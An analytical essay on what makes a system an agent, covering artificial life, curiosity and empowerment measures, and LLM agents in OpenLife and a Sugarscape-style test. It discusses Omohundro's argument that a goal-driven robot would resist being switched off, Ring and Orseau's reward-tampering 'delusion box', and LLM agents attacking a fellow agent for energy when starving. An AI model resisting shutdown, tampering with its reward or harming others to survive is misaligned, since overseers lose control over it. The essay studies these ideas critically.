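Suppose food disappears every hundredth day, and a creature keeps an internal count of the days. Knowing the count would help a researcher predict when the creature will be in danger, even if the creature never used the count. So the researcher also resets the count without changing the creature's energy. If the creature then fails to store food in time, the count was guiding its behaviour. Harm from a disruption would not be enough evidence on its own either, because blocking a hunger signal would also harm a creature that only reacted to present needs.

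An engineer could build a robot that passed both parts of this test. López-Díaz and Gershenson therefore also ask how far a system makes its own "interpreters", the structures that turn signals into useful effects. Their semantic closure index is

$$\text{SCI}=\frac{\sum_i w_i a_i b_i}{\sum_i w_i}$$

where *wᵢ* is the importance of interpreter *i* to the system's viability. The value of *aᵢ* is 1 if the system itself produces or maintains the interpreter, and *bᵢ* is 1 if disturbing the interpreter disrupts the link between sensing and acting. Otherwise they are 0. A robot might have three working interpreters with weights of 5, 3 and 2. If it maintained only the least important one, its index would be 0.2, while a cell that made all three would score 1.

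López-Díaz and Gershenson acknowledge that nobody has yet calibrated these measures on real systems, and that researchers must choose the boundary and timescale before applying them. They have proposed a way to test the theory but have no experimental support for it yet.

### Which artificial systems qualify

They class thermostats and other fixed controllers as non-agents, because somebody else specifies what these devices sense and control and what counts as success. A large language model on its own doesn't qualify either, because it does not make or maintain its hardware, its energy supply or its standards of success. They allow that it could become part of a larger physical system that did these things, but the agent would then be the whole system.

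Self-reproduction isn't enough either. Chemists have made polymer vesicles, tiny non-living compartments that grow and reproduce. López-Díaz and Gershenson treat them almost as a negative control, saying that if the vesicles scored as strongly agentive, the measures would be too permissive. They leave open the case of xenobots, which are collections of frog cells, because it depends on whether xenobots can repair or rebuild their links between sensing and acting after an unfamiliar disturbance.

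The theory requires an agent to physically produce itself, though the agent doesn't have to be biological. A simulation of an agent doesn't count as one, so Ackley and Littman's foraging creature fails the first condition.

Other researchers set a much lower standard. *Discovering Sensorimotor Agency in Cellular Automata using Diversity Search* (2024) describes a search for "sensorimotor agents" in Lenia, a continuous relative of the Game of Life. Lenia starts with no bodies or sensors. To count as an agent, a pattern has to form by itself, move, and keep its integrity by sensing and reacting to disturbances, all through local rules. A glider that steered around an obstacle that would destroy it would fit this description well, so by this standard a system that does nothing but survive can be an agent.

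The two standards partly serve different purposes, since *A Matter of Time* is a theory of biological agency. It also combines two requirements, and a system can meet one without the other. The first is that the system anticipates. This is a real difference in what a system can do, and researchers can test for it in a robot as well as in a cell. The second is that the system makes its own anticipatory structure, which concerns whose goal it is pursuing. Someone who accepts that a built-in goal can be a robot's own has no obvious reason to deny that a built-in ability to anticipate can be its own too.

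### Food and safety: one goal or two

Covrigaru and Lindsay hold that autonomous systems have several top-level goals to choose among. This suggests another reason to think survival is not enough, since a creature that aims only to survive seems to have just one top-level goal. Yet it may have to choose between food and safety, which look like two separate goals.

Suppose a creature is hiding in a tree from a carnivore and must come down to eat. When it is hungry, it has a 30% risk of starving that day if it stays in the tree and a 10% risk of being caught if it comes down. After a good meal, the risk of starving falls to 1%, while the risk of being caught stays at 10%. A creature that only minimised its chance of dying that day would come down when hungry and stay in the tree when full. It would look as if it had two competing goals, although a single goal determined both decisions.

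In a 2008 lecture, AI researcher Steve Omohundro described a similar conflict, in which a robot that plays both chess and checkers has to decide how much weight to give each game (Omohundro, 2009, *AGI-08 Talk*). It can do this with a utility function, which assigns a number to each outcome according to how desirable it is. Without consistent preferences, an agent can waste its resources. If it preferred Memphis to New York, New York to Chicago, and Chicago to Memphis, it could travel in circles forever without ending up better off by its own standards.

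A utility function lets a system compare goals, but it does not turn them into one goal. The robot may value chess and checkers independently, even though a single number represents how much it values each outcome. Similarly, the foraging creature may have several goals despite its single score, since the score might rise for plants and fall for carnivores whether or not either affected its survival.

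An experimenter could tell the cases apart by making food irrelevant to survival, for example by keeping the creature's energy permanently full. A creature that valued food only as a means of staying alive would stop taking risks to get it once it discovered the change, so one that still came down from the tree to eat would have food as a separate goal. The experimenter could also make carnivores harmless and see whether the creature kept avoiding them.

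If food and safety are only means to survival, the creature has one top-level goal, like a chess program, and does not meet Covrigaru and Lindsay's requirement of several. Having several goals may make a system more autonomous, but requiring them for agency is too strict. A person who cared only about finishing a novel would still act whenever they sat down to write.

### Agents that do not aim to survive

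Survival may also be unnecessary for agency. Suppose a program's agenda is to find duplicate files on a computer, remove them and then delete itself. The program would be an agent under Franklin and Graesser's definition.

Under their definition, an agent need not have an urge to survive, just as it need not be able to learn. It has such an urge if one of its goals is to continue existing and its own behaviour strongly affects whether it does. Someone might instead use the urge to distinguish living things from other agents, but that would exclude living people who no longer want to live.

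Fatal actions are a harder problem for the enactive view. A honeybee that stings a person usually dies, because its barbed sting stays in the skin and tears its abdomen. Barandiaran and colleagues require an agent's adjustments to help maintain some of its own processes, and a fatal sting maintains nothing in the bee's body. For bees, it is plausible that the agent is the colony, which the sting protects, but this doesn't cover a person who drowns while trying to save a stranger's child.

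A defender of the enactive view could require only that an agent generally maintain itself, without requiring every action to contribute. The rescuer ate, slept and avoided traffic for years before entering the water, so they would qualify. This is a reasonable answer, but it makes survival a background condition of agency instead of the aim of each action, since the rescuer's goal in the water is to save the child.

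### Habits that keep themselves going

If habits can sustain themselves and have norms of their own, agency may be less closely tied to bodily survival. According to *Attention is all they need* (2024), the patterns that habitual actions produce resemble living systems because their identity depends on the conditions under which people perform those actions. Smoking, for example, strengthens the pattern of brain activity that leads to more smoking. The pattern also relies on a fairly stable environment in which cigarettes are easy to get.

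A smoking habit can therefore succeed by its own standard while damaging the smoker's body. *Attention is all they need* treats the agent as a whole network of habits, and calls a habit "bad" if it endangers the network. Smoking would be a bad habit in this sense if it ruined a runner's training and social life, whether or not it also harmed the runner's lungs.

In *Investigations of an Adaptive and Autonomous Sensorimotor Individual*, Matthew Egbert (2018) used a simple simulated robot to study whether such patterns could meet the 2009 definition. The robot's controller, an "iterant deformable sensorimotor medium", turns repeated behaviour into something like a habit. It makes the robot more likely to repeat combinations of sensing and moving it has often gone through. Combinations the robot stops repeating gradually lose their influence.

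Egbert argued that some of the structures that form in this way are autonomous individuals and can adapt to changes in their environment in ways that help them persist. He compared this adaptation with two ways bacteria find food. In one, the bacterium's metabolism influences where it swims. In the other, the bacterium follows a chemical whether or not doing so benefits its metabolism.

In Egbert's simulation, a pattern of behaviour persists, and it could persist without doing anything to preserve the robot's body. The example therefore supports separating agency from bodily survival, though an agent must still maintain something of itself. It also makes it less clear what the agent is. If each self-sustaining habit were an agent, a smoker would contain an agent whose goal was to keep smoking. Treating the whole network of habits as the agent avoids this but does not solve the problem of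 the rescuer, whose habits end when their body dies.

### Why most goals give a reason to survive

Even an agent that places no value on its own existence may have to survive to get what it does value. *The basic AI drives* (Omohundro, 2008) makes an influential argument that sufficiently advanced systems of almost any design would tend to protect themselves.

His lecture applies the argument to a robot that only aims to play chess. The robot will play no more games if somebody turns it off or destroys it, so it will try to prevent this and give a very low value to any action that allows it. For the robot, preventing itself from being unplugged is what *rational agents have universal drives* (2013) calls an "instrumental subgoal". The robot would also have reason to strengthen its body and keep spare copies of its data. If its utility function contained nothing except chess, it would have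 no reason to avoid harming the person trying to unplug it.

Omohundro called such tendencies "drives", but they are almost the opposite of drives in Franklin's sense. Franklin held that an agent's goals derive from its drives, whereas Omohundro's drive for self-protection derives from whatever other goal the system has.

A small calculation shows what the argument depends on. Let *p* be the chance that the system's goal comes about if it survives, and *q* the chance if it doesn't. An action that increases its chance of surviving by *s* then increases the chance of reaching the goal by

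$$s(p-q)$$

Suppose a chess robot's goal is for its team to win tomorrow's match. If the team has a 90% chance of winning with the robot and no chance without it, an action that raises the robot's chance of surviving by 50 percentage points raises the team's chance of winning by 45 points. If an identical robot can take its place, the team's chance is the same either way, and the robot has no reason to protect itself. If the goal is easier to reach without the robot, its survival makes success less likely, so it has a reason to let somebody switch it off.

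The argument therefore applies to most goals but not all. Omohundro (2008) also said these tendencies would be present "unless explicitly counteracted", so designers might be able to prevent them. For the argument to apply, the system must also be able to foresee that it will fail to reach its goal if it stops existing. The foraging creature, which learns only from changes in its score, can't work out that it must stay alive to score.

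### A reward-seeker that behaves like a survivor

In *Delusion, Survival, and Intelligent Agents* (2011), Mark Ring and Laurent Orseau described a case in which a means to a goal becomes almost impossible to distinguish from an end. They studied variations on AIXI, a theoretical agent that considers every computable environment it might be in. No computer could run such an agent, but researchers can use it to ask what an ideal agent would do.

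They gave the agent a "delusion box", a mechanism that lets it alter what its sensors report. A reinforcement-learning agent receives its reward as part of this input, on a scale from 0 to 1, so it can program the box to show a reward of 1 at every step. Let *P* be the probability it gives to having such a box, and *r̄* the average reward it expects if it has one but doesn't use it. Using the box is worth more than *P* per step, and not using it is worth less than 1 − *P*(1 − *r̄*). It will therefore use the box at the latest when

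$$P>\frac{1}{2-\bar r}$$

If the agent expects an average reward of 0.5 without using the box, it will start using the box by the time it is two-thirds sure that the box exists.

Up to this point, nothing could harm the agent. Ring and Orseau then let the environment rewrite the agent's program, so the agent could in effect die. For comparison, they defined a survival agent that gets a utility of 1 at each step if its code is still the original, and 0 otherwise.

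They compared the two agents in a simple case where the environment can replace the reward-seeker's program only with a "simpleton" that always takes the same action and sets the reward to 0. The reward-seeker still receives accurate information about the world alongside its false reward. It can use the box to get a reward of 1 as long as its code is intact, and it gets 0 once that code is replaced. Its reward is therefore 1 exactly when the survival agent's utility is 1. If both agents know their environment completely, the best behaviour for one is also the best for the other.

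Ring and Orseau expected agents that had to learn about their environment to eventually behave in much the same way. They did not prove this, and they presented their results as "statements" with "arguments" because not all were rigorous theorems. The survival agent will eventually stop trying an action that deletes its code for a single step and then restores it, so it may never discover that the action has become safe.

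An agent that seeks knowledge also needs to keep its code intact, because otherwise it can't choose informative actions. But intact code doesn't guarantee that the agent will learn anything, and altering its own inputs would hide the world it is trying to learn about. Survival is necessary for this agent's success but not sufficient, so Ring and Orseau concluded that it could not be reduced to a survival agent.

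"Delusion, Survival, and Intelligent Agents" says that reward-seekers and some of the other agents become "mere survival agents". This goes further than the paper's argument, which shows only that two different goals lead to the same behaviour while the delusion box, which lets an agent alter its own inputs, keeps working. If the box broke, the reward-seeker would have a reason to risk its code to repair it, but the survival agent would have a reason only if the repair made it safer.

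The result also depends on the agent valuing its inputs. Omohundro noted that a chess robot can simply change its internal record of wins if it aims to increase that number, but this doesn't help if it aims to win actual games. *Wireheading, the Delusion Box and Model-Based Utility Functions* recommends a similar solution, in which the agent's utility depends on its model of the world. The agent then needs an accurate model, since someone who mistakes a pistol for a hair dryer may shoot themselves. Such an agent would gain nothing from the delusion box, so it would need to do more than survive.

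### Telling an end from a means

An observer can distinguish survival as an end from survival as a means by finding situations in which survival no longer helps with the other goal. Two chess robots might protect themselves equally well during a tournament, although one aims only to survive and the other aims only to win games. They would behave differently in these situations:

| Situation | Robot that aims only to survive | Robot that aims only to win |
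|---|---|---|
| It has played its last game and knows there will be no more | Keeps protecting itself | Has no reason to protect itself |
| An equally good robot can play and win in its place | Resists being switched off | Has no reason to resist |
| It can stay safe forever in a room where it can never play | Enters the room | Stays out |
| It can win its final game only by burning out its own circuits | Loses the game | Wins and is destroyed |

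The last game gives the clearest result if the robot knows that no others will follow. Ring and Orseau's goal-seeking agent is a good theoretical example because it can gain utility from its goal only once, so surviving longer after achieving it can't increase its utility. A real robot might be unsure whether it had won, or might expect somebody to give it another task, and either would be a reason to stay in working order.

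A robot might also keep protecting itself because a designer gave it a fixed rule. A rover that recharges after its final visit may only be following its battery limit. The observer could test for this by offering the robot a form of protection that the rule doesn't cover, like the lever that kept carnivores away.

A robot can aim both to survive and to win games. It might risk a little damage to win an important game but refuse to risk destruction. A robot that aimed only to win might make the same choices if it expected to play many more games. To tell the two apart, the observer would need to see what each robot did when no games remained.

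## Apply the tests to other loosely specified aims

A designer could also build a robot to be curious, to keep its options open or to keep doing different things. Like survival, these aims don't specify a state to reach. Whether they can be agendas depends on what would count as failing at them, whether the robot's behaviour responds to failure, and whose aims they are.

### Curiosity

Psychologists have explained exploration by an attraction to novelty, surprise or challenge, but they often defined these words vaguely, as Oudeyer, Kaplan and Hafner (2007) pointed out in *Intrinsic Motivation Systems for Autonomous Mental Development*. Anyone who wants to build a curious robot therefore has to replace these words with something a program can calculate.

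Another loosely specified aim is to maximize prediction error. A robot with this aim learns to predict what it will sense after each action, then chooses the action whose result it expects to predict worst. In *The Playground Experiment*, Oudeyer, Kaplan and colleagues (2004) considered what such a robot would do in a room with a television showing only "snow". It would watch the screen for hours, because nothing is harder to predict. The robot would be doing what its formula specifies, though not what its designers meant by curiosity.

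The computer scientist Jürgen Schmidhuber proposed a reward for improvement instead. In *Driven by Compression Progress* (2008), he describes an agent that stores what it senses as compactly as it can, and gets a curiosity reward when it discovers a regularity that lets it store the same data in less space. Suppose it has recorded 1,000 readings of a lamp, at one bit each, and then notices that the lamp is on every other second. It can now replace the list with a short rule. The agent gets a large reward for this discovery, but none for watching the lamp any longer. It also gets none for watching television static, which has no regularity to discover. *Interestingness as an Inductive Heuristic for Future Compression Progress* (2026) continues this line of research.

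Oudeyer and his collaborators measured improvement as learning progress, the fall in the robot's average prediction error over a period τ:

$$LP=E_{\text{mean}}(t-\tau)-E_{\text{mean}}(t)$$

This still leaves a loophole. If the robot's average error is 0.5 when it watches snow and 0 when its eyes are shut, shutting its eyes looks like progress of 0.5 every time. To prevent this, their program sorts situations into groups and compares each error only with earlier errors in similar situations. Watching snow then scores 0.5 − 0.5 = 0, and keeping its eyes shut scores 0 − 0 = 0.

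In a simulation from the 2007 paper, a wheeled robot tried to predict its distance from a toy that responded to the robot's sounds. One range of frequencies made the toy move at random, so there was nothing to learn. Another made it jump to the robot, so the distance was easy to predict. A third made it stand still, so the distance depended in a complicated way on the robot's wheels. The robot made sounds in all three ranges for the first 250 steps, then concentrated on the easy range, and later moved on to the complicated one. It consistently avoided the range that made the toy move at random.

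The researchers also put a Sony robot dog on a baby's play mat with one toy it could bite and another it could hit. Each run took hours, so they simulated it 200 times using records of several thousand of the robot's actions. Without being programmed to, the simulated robot repeatedly bit the right toy for a period in every run, and repeatedly hit the right toy for a period in 78% of runs.

For these robots, an action fails if they learn nothing from it, and their behaviour responds to that. Oudeyer and colleagues note that the part of the program that calculates the reward can belong to the robot itself. That makes the aim the robot's own in Franklin and Graesser's sense, but not in the enactive sense, because nothing in the robot breaks down when it stops learning. The aim also doesn't include survival. The 2007 robots predicted learning progress only for their next action, so nothing steered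 them away from an instructive action that would destroy them.

"Curiosity" can also refer to different quantities. *Curiosity-driven development of action and language in robots through self-exploration* (2026) compares robots with no curiosity, robots curious about vision, touch and their own posture, and robots curious about all their senses. Curiosity in that study is a term in a free-energy formula, so a robot that counts as curious by that measure might not count as curious in the play-mat experiment.

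### Empowerment

Most people would rather own a corkscrew than not, even if they have no wine to open. Salge, Glackin and Polani (2013), in *Empowerment*, use this example to introduce a measure of how many options an agent has. Klyubin, Polani and Nehaniv, in *All Else Being Equal Be Empowered* (2005), had defined empowerment as the greatest amount of information that an agent's actions can carry about what it will sense later:

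$$\mathfrak{E}=\max_{p(a)} I(A;S)$$

Here *A* is a sequence of *n* actions, *S* is the sensor reading that follows, and *I* is the average number of bits the reading provides about the actions. The maximum is over every way of choosing the actions because empowerment measures what the agent could do rather than what it does.

If each action has one definite result, empowerment is the base-2 logarithm of the number of results the agent can tell apart. A creature with four actions that lead to four different sensor readings has log₂ 4 = 2 bits of empowerment. If two of the actions lead to the same reading, it has log₂ 3, or about 1.58 bits. Klyubin and colleagues suggested treating death as a state in which every action has the same effect, which gives log₂ 1 = 0.

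Salge and colleagues point out that a creature that maximises empowerment will therefore tend to avoid death, but they also treat zero empowerment as equivalent to death. A healthy creature sealed in a box where nothing it does changes what it senses has zero empowerment. An empowerment-maximiser would have no reason to prefer the box to death, whereas a creature that aimed to survive would choose the box.

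Klyubin and colleagues calculated five-step empowerment for an agent on an endless grid. It could move in four directions or stay still, and it sensed its own position. It could reach 61 squares in five steps, so its empowerment was log₂ 61, or about 5.93 bits, wherever it stood. They then added a box:

| Type of box | Agent senses the box | Agent doesn't sense the box |
|---|---|---|
| Fixed | Falls to as little as 5.86 bits near the box | Falls to as little as 5.86 bits near the box |
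| Pushable | Rises to as much as 7.79 bits near the box | Stays at 5.93 bits everywhere |

A fixed box blocks some routes. If the agent can push the box, it has more options because it can leave the box in different places, but these options count only if the agent can perceive them.

These figures describe the world, not an agent's behaviour in it. In *Complex behavior from intrinsic motivation to occupy future action-state path space*, Ramírez-Ruiz, Grytskyy and colleagues (2024) tested agents that moved towards the accessible state with the most empowerment. In a world of four rooms where moving used energy, the agents spent their time in the middle of a room, where the most places were within reach, and went to the food when their energy ran low. They responded to the loss of options, including the loss that starvation would cause.

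The empowerment formula specifies no task, but a designer must still choose how many steps it covers and what the agent senses. *Multi-Agent Empowerment and Emergence of Complex Behavior in Groups* (2026) makes the second choice explicit with a "sensor" that selects which parts of the future state the agent seeks to control. Adding a pushable box's position to the sensor gives the agent a reason to go near the box, even though the formula stays the same.

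### Maximum occupancy

Ramírez-Ruiz and colleagues proposed that agents try to have as varied a future as possible, which they call the maximum occupancy principle. An agent in state *s* chooses how to behave so as to maximise

$$V(s)=\mathbb{E}\left[\sum_{t=0}^{\infty}\gamma^t\big(\alpha H(A\mid s_t)+\beta H(S'\mid s_t,a_t)\big)\right]$$

The first entropy, *H*(*A*|*sₜ*), is high when the agent spreads its choices over many actions. The second is high when an action could lead to many different states. The weights α and β determine how much each kind of variety matters, and γ discounts the future.

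Suppose α = 1, β = 0 and γ = 0.9. A creature that always has four safe actions can choose evenly among them and score ln 4, or about 1.39, at every step, for a discounted total of about 13.9. A dead creature can only stay where it is, so it scores ln 1 = 0 from then on. The researchers say their framework therefore includes a "survival instinct", though it has no separate reward for being alive.

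Survival is only a means here. If the creature must choose between an action that leads to that safe life and one that kills it, the formula's best policy still gives the fatal action a probability of about 1 in 260,000, because the extra variety is worth a tiny chance of death. That probability would be zero if the creature only wanted to live.

A test with a simulated mouse and cat showed a larger difference. The mouse needed food and could lead the cat around an obstacle to reach it. One mouse maximised the variety of its future actions, while another received only a reward of 1 for each step it was alive. Ramírez-Ruiz and colleagues made the reward-driven mouse act at random just often enough for the two to live equally long on average. The reward-driven mouse still led the cat clockwise in up to 90% of cases, while the variety-maximising mouse used both directions about equally. The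 variety-maximising mouse also ran from the cat when it had plenty of energy and risked being caught when it was close to starving, so it could behave very predictably when its future depended on it.

The experiment is good evidence that two creatures can live equally long while pursuing different aims. It doesn't show that variety helps a creature survive, because the researchers matched the lifespans. They also proved that, in a world without chance, one kind of agent based on the free energy principle behaves exactly like the mouse rewarded only for being alive.

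If β is above zero, the agent also values unpredictable results, which can put its life at risk. Some of these agents spent much of their time in a room where every step took them to a random neighbouring square. Agents that looked further ahead tended to avoid this room, because they couldn't reliably get energy there. *Intrinsic motivation as constrained entropy maximization* (2025) suggests that the agents appear to have goals because they value long-term variety.

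The agent's choices follow from the formula, but the researchers decided what would count as death. In another test, a cart balancing a pole "died" when the pole leaned more than 36 degrees. Nothing in the cart depended on the pole staying up, so the aim was not the cart's own in the enactive sense, just as curiosity was not the robot dog's own.

An observer could tell the three aims apart by offering an agent a choice of surroundings:

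| Situation | Learning progress | Empowerment | Maximum occupancy |
|---|---|---|---|
| A large, safe room with nothing left to learn | Leaves for somewhere new | Stays near the middle | Stays and keeps varying its movements |
| A room where actions have random effects | Leaves when its predictions stop improving | Leaves | Depends on β and on how far ahead it looks |
| A cramped cell where a lamp flashes in a pattern it hasn't learned | Enters | Stays out | Mostly stays out |
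| An instructive action that would destroy it | May take it | Avoids it | Almost always avoids it |

### "Do something worthwhile"

Once a designer has set the parameters, each of these formulas determines which courses of action are better than others, even though the aims sound vague. Suppose instead that a robot in a library is told to "do something worthwhile" and has no information about what is worthwhile. It could shelve books, count the ceiling tiles or stand still, and none of these would be a failure, because the instruction doesn't make any of them better than the others. A person would do better with the same instruction, but only because people already have rough standards, by which helping a reader is more worthwhile than counting tiles.

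Somebody might supply the standard later. If the robot is told to do whatever the librarian eventually calls worthwhile, it resembles Franklin and Graesser's agent that obeys George. The robot already has an agenda, because it can fail by leaving the building before she speaks.

Meanwhile, the robot could keep its options open. Salge and colleagues leave open the question of when maximising empowerment would help with a task that somebody specifies later. *Goal Revelation as a Bridge Between Information-Theoretic Empowerment and Capability-Based Human Power* (2026) points out that empowerment contains no variable for a goal, but measures it in bits, so that it can be compared with uncertainty about which goal a person has. If the librarian is equally likely to choose any of eight tasks, that uncertainty is log₂ 8 = 3 bits. A robot with 2 bits of empowerment can reliably bring about only four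 different results, so it can't be ready for all eight tasks if each needs a different result. Three bits might not be enough either, since the eight results may be the wrong ones. Salge and colleagues similarly acknowledge that an agent that maximises empowerment won't seek a desired state in which its empowerment would be low.

The robot itself might also supply the standard. Whether it then has an agenda depends on how it does so, as three hypothetical library robots can illustrate.

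The first system chooses whichever task has recently taught it the most. Learning was already its agenda before it chose a task, and shelving books is a goal that serves that agenda.

The second system picks a task at random each morning and keeps to it all day. Before it picks, no task would be a mistake to choose. Once it has picked "shelve the books", a book on the floor counts as a failure, so the system has an agenda only after it has picked.

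The third robot does something and then declares it worthwhile. It can't fail, so it never has an agenda, however many standards it announces. An observer could tell it from the second robot by taking away the books halfway through the morning. The second would look for them, while the third would declare that standing in an empty aisle was worthwhile. The same test would work if the robot got its verdicts from a language model.

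Many human projects lie between the second robot and the third. A poet may start without knowing what the poem is about and work out what she wants by crossing out lines. Her standard changes as she writes, but at each stage some lines fall short of it and she replaces them. If she changed the standard every time a line fell short, she would be like the third robot. There is no exact number of changes at which a standard stops guiding the work.

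### Whether avoidable failure is enough

One could propose that a loose aim supports agency if some outcomes would count as failing at it and the system acts to avoid them. The aims of the curious robot and both mice would meet this test, but the third library robot's would not. Survival would also meet it if the creature responds to the danger of dying.

The "acts to avoid" definition also seems to include a marble in a bowl. Someone could say the marble's aim is to be at the bottom, since it rolls back whenever it is pushed up the side. The scrambling test helps here if the experimenter measures success at the aim instead of survival. Scrambling a thermostat's readings makes the room drift out of its temperature range, but the marble has no readings to scramble, because gravity pulls it back directly. "Acts to avoid" should therefore mean that the system's response depends on information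 about how well it is achieving its aim.

That still isn't enough to identify the aim. Klyubin and colleagues note that a designer could use empowerment to select agents in an evolutionary search, and that the agents would then behave as though they were maximising empowerment without knowing anything about it. Like the turtle hatchlings that crawl towards street lights, they might only be following a cue that usually leads to more options.

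Whether an aim fails also depends on the world the system is in. In a maze of 100 squares, an agent that looks 100 steps ahead may be able to reach every square from every other. Its empowerment is then log₂ 100 everywhere, so it has no reason to go anywhere in particular. Salge and colleagues call this the "Tragedy of the Greek Gods". If the agent looked only five steps ahead, the same formula would lead it out of dead ends. Similarly, the best policy for an occupancy-maximiser in empty space is to move at random, so nobody could distinguish it from a system with no aim until there was a wall, a predator or a shortage of food.

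The thermostat is the hardest case because it meets the proposal even with these refinements. Its aim fails if the room gets cold, and it uses information about the temperature to prevent that. Franklin and Graesser would accept this result.

To exclude a thermostat, one could require that the outcomes be failures for the system as well as for its aim. This is the enactive condition, and it would also exclude the curious robot and both mice. A weaker requirement, adapted from Bickhard's account of self-maintaining systems, is that the system can switch between ways of avoiding failure. An ordinary thermostat doesn't meet this requirement, but one that could switch between a heater, a window and a blind would.

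## Judge a real case of artificial life agents that must pay to keep running

The curious robot and the simulated mice each had a formula or a reward that ranked their possible actions. Atsushi Masumori, Takashi Ikegami and three colleagues in Japan have built artificial life agents with neither. Their June 2026 paper, *OpenLife*, describes six agents that run on large language models, can access the internet and must pay for every moment they are active. The researchers counted an agent as dead if its money ran out.

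### A budget as a metabolism

A language model on its own does nothing until somebody sends it a request, and it keeps no memory of the request afterwards. OpenLife instead wakes the agent with a timer, the "heartbeat". The agent then reads text files describing who it is, how it should act and what happened before. Background programs store its experiences as a network of short statements, check its messages and wallet, and suggest things it could do. The agent can rewrite these text files, so each session affects how the next one starts.

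Every call to the language model costs money, which the system subtracts from the agent's budget. The "metabolism" is only this bookkeeping, but it means the agent can fail by running out of money. Waking, thinking and writing all reduce the budget, so the agent has a reason to save, wait, choose between projects or look for income.

The first agent, which later took the name sami, initially woke every five minutes. In *$600 to Live* (2026), a post under its own name, sami reports waking more than 40 times in one night with nothing to do. The notes it wrote about going back to sleep used up 85 cents of a one-dollar daily budget, or about two cents per waking. The researchers describe the same problem and say they lengthened the interval. The agent then rewrote its self-description as a greeting to whichever session woke up next, which the researchers did not take as proof of a stable identity.

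Sami's posts add detail that the paper lacks, but they are weak evidence. A language model wrote them, they are unverified, and many also advertise its books.

### Judgement in words instead of a score

The researchers thought that an agent on the open internet could have no fixed objective to score its behaviour against, so they replaced the numerical reward of reinforcement learning with a language model's assessment. One process divides the agent's recent activity into actions and their outcomes, and the language model comments on how each went. If an agent posted the same article on ten websites and got one irritated reply, the comment might be that posting was cheap but damaged the agent's reputation. Another process looks for lessons that recur across several episodes and writes them into the agent's policy file, which the agent may follow or ignore. The language model stays the same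 throughout, and only the text it reads changes.

The researchers keep the comments in words because, they argue, reducing them to a single number would bring back a fixed objective. But the agent still has standards, which come from what the judging model learned from human writing and from its developers. If that model rates honest essays above profitable ones, its comments will push the agent towards honest essays even when this shortens the agent's life. Like the evaluation network of Ackley and Littman's creature, the judge can help or hinder survival. The researchers have not yet measured whether its comments improve the agents' behaviour.

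### Twelve weeks online

The paper covers about twelve weeks, to mid-June 2026. The agents started with 600 dollars and were to run until they had spent it, and none earned enough to continue. From 9 May the researchers kept them running with an allowance of 15 dollars a day. The researchers said the agents earned too little because they were not yet good at sustaining work they had chosen themselves, and because programs have almost no way to earn money online, since signing up for a service often requires a phone number or a test meant to keep programs out. In *79 Days, $2,370 Spent, $50 Earned*, sami lists two publishing platforms that closed its accounts and a marketplace for AI agents that rejected all its bids.

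Around day 79, sami compiled its essays into a short book, and on day 85 a stranger bought it for 5 dollars, worth eight hours of the allowance. The researchers describe this as the first income an OpenLife agent earned on its own. Sami's version differs from theirs, as one of its posts records a budget of 30 dollars a day and a 50-dollar contract in the second week. According to *What It's Like When the Fourth Volume Sells*, sami had made eleven sales, worth 55 dollars, by 12 August. That would cover less than four days of the allowance. The post also credits Masumori with setting up the storefront and payments for the latest volume.

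The agents' behaviour changed most clearly in their messages on Discord, a chat service. The researchers classed a message as a reaction if somebody else had written in the previous 15 minutes, and otherwise as self-initiated. At first nearly all messages were reactions. Self-initiated messages rose steeply from late April and came to make up the majority.

However, in late April the researchers had also changed the agents' instructions to describe them as artificial life instead of assistants. They acknowledge that this "plausibly drove much of the behavioral shift" and that they can't cleanly separate emergent behaviour from the effects of the new description. They also added programs during the run, often at the agents' request, and did not hide the project's purpose from them. Sami's *Week 1* (2026) places a change of this kind in the first week, which, if right, means that even the early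 messages are not a clean baseline.

The measure is flawed because a message can count as self-initiated even when a timer woke the agent that sent it. The allowance also reduced the total number of messages, which made quiet gaps of 15 minutes more likely. This could partly explain why the share of self-initiated messages stayed high after 9 May.

Reviewers raised similar problems with a paper that sami wrote about itself and submitted to an artificial life conference. According to *The Paper Got Rejected. Here Is What It Cost* (2026), they objected that outsiders funded the agent, that the study had no baseline, and that the subject of the study had produced and analysed its own data.

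### Language models in a world without food

The OpenLife researchers suspected that language models were already disposed to preserve themselves, partly because of an experiment in Masumori and Ikegami's *Do Large Language Model Agents Exhibit a Survival Instinct?* (2025). The experiment used a simulated world modelled on Sugarscape, a simulation in which simple agents compete for food on a grid.

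The agents lived on a grid of 30 by 30 squares. An agent used 2 units of energy to move and 1 to stay still, gained 50 from a food source, and died when it ran out. An agent with 150 units could reproduce. Agents could also give energy to one another, or kill another agent and take its energy. Their instructions included these rules but did not tell them to survive. When food was plentiful, agents running on GPT-4o-mini reproduced anyway, and their numbers grew exponentially.

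In the test of scarcity, two agents started next to each other with 20 units each and no food anywhere. In a separate test, the instructions told an agent to collect treasure to the north within 20 steps. The route was safe in one version. In the other it crossed a poison area, and the instructions warned that an agent that stepped on the poison would die soon. Masumori and Ikegami tested eight models:

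| Model | Attacked when starving | Attacked when starving in a "game" | Carried out the safe task | Carried out the dangerous task |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 83% | 17% | 100% | 33% |
| GPT-4o-mini | 0% | 0% | 50% | 33% |
| GPT-4.1 | 0% | 0% | 100% | 100% |
| GPT-4.1-mini | 0% | 0% | 100% | 33% |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 0% | 0% | 100% | 100% |
| Claude 3.5 Haiku | 0% | 0% | 100% | 33% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 50% | 50% | 100% | 100% |
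| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 50% | 0% | 100% | 83% |

All these percentages are multiples of one sixth, which suggests that each condition had six trials. If so, GPT-4o attacked in five of six trials, and a model at 33% gave up the dangerous task in four.

Masumori and Ikegami concluded that all the models showed survival-oriented behaviour in some form. A system that aimed to survive should protect itself in both tests, but only GPT-4o did so in most trials. Gemini 2.5 Pro attacked in half its trials but always entered the poison. Claude 3.5 Haiku usually refused the poison but gave energy away in 83% of its trials without food. GPT-4.1 and Claude Sonnet 4 never attacked and never refused. Masumori and Ikegami could include every model because they also counted reproduction and concern for the group as survival-oriented, a standard so broad that it is hard to see what an agent could have done to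 fail it.

The refusals are also ambiguous. The models that always entered the poison got fewer than seven squares north on average, compared with about 13 or 14 on the safe route, so the poison probably stopped most of them before they reached the treasure. An agent that expected this would have had no reason to enter, even if it cared only about the task.

### A goal, an imitation or a role

Masumori and Ikegami suggested that the agents behave this way because people write constantly about danger, scarcity and staying alive, so a model that learns to predict human text also learns to reason in those terms. Before one attack, an agent sent its victim the message "Apologies, but I need energy to survive," which a character in a story might also say. Masumori and Ikegami left open whether such behaviour reflects a real goal or sophisticated pattern matching.

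The agents might also have been playing the part that the instructions described. Nobody told them to survive, but the instructions were worded as if each agent were a living creature. They gave its age in "steps survived", listed its descendants and asked about its feelings.

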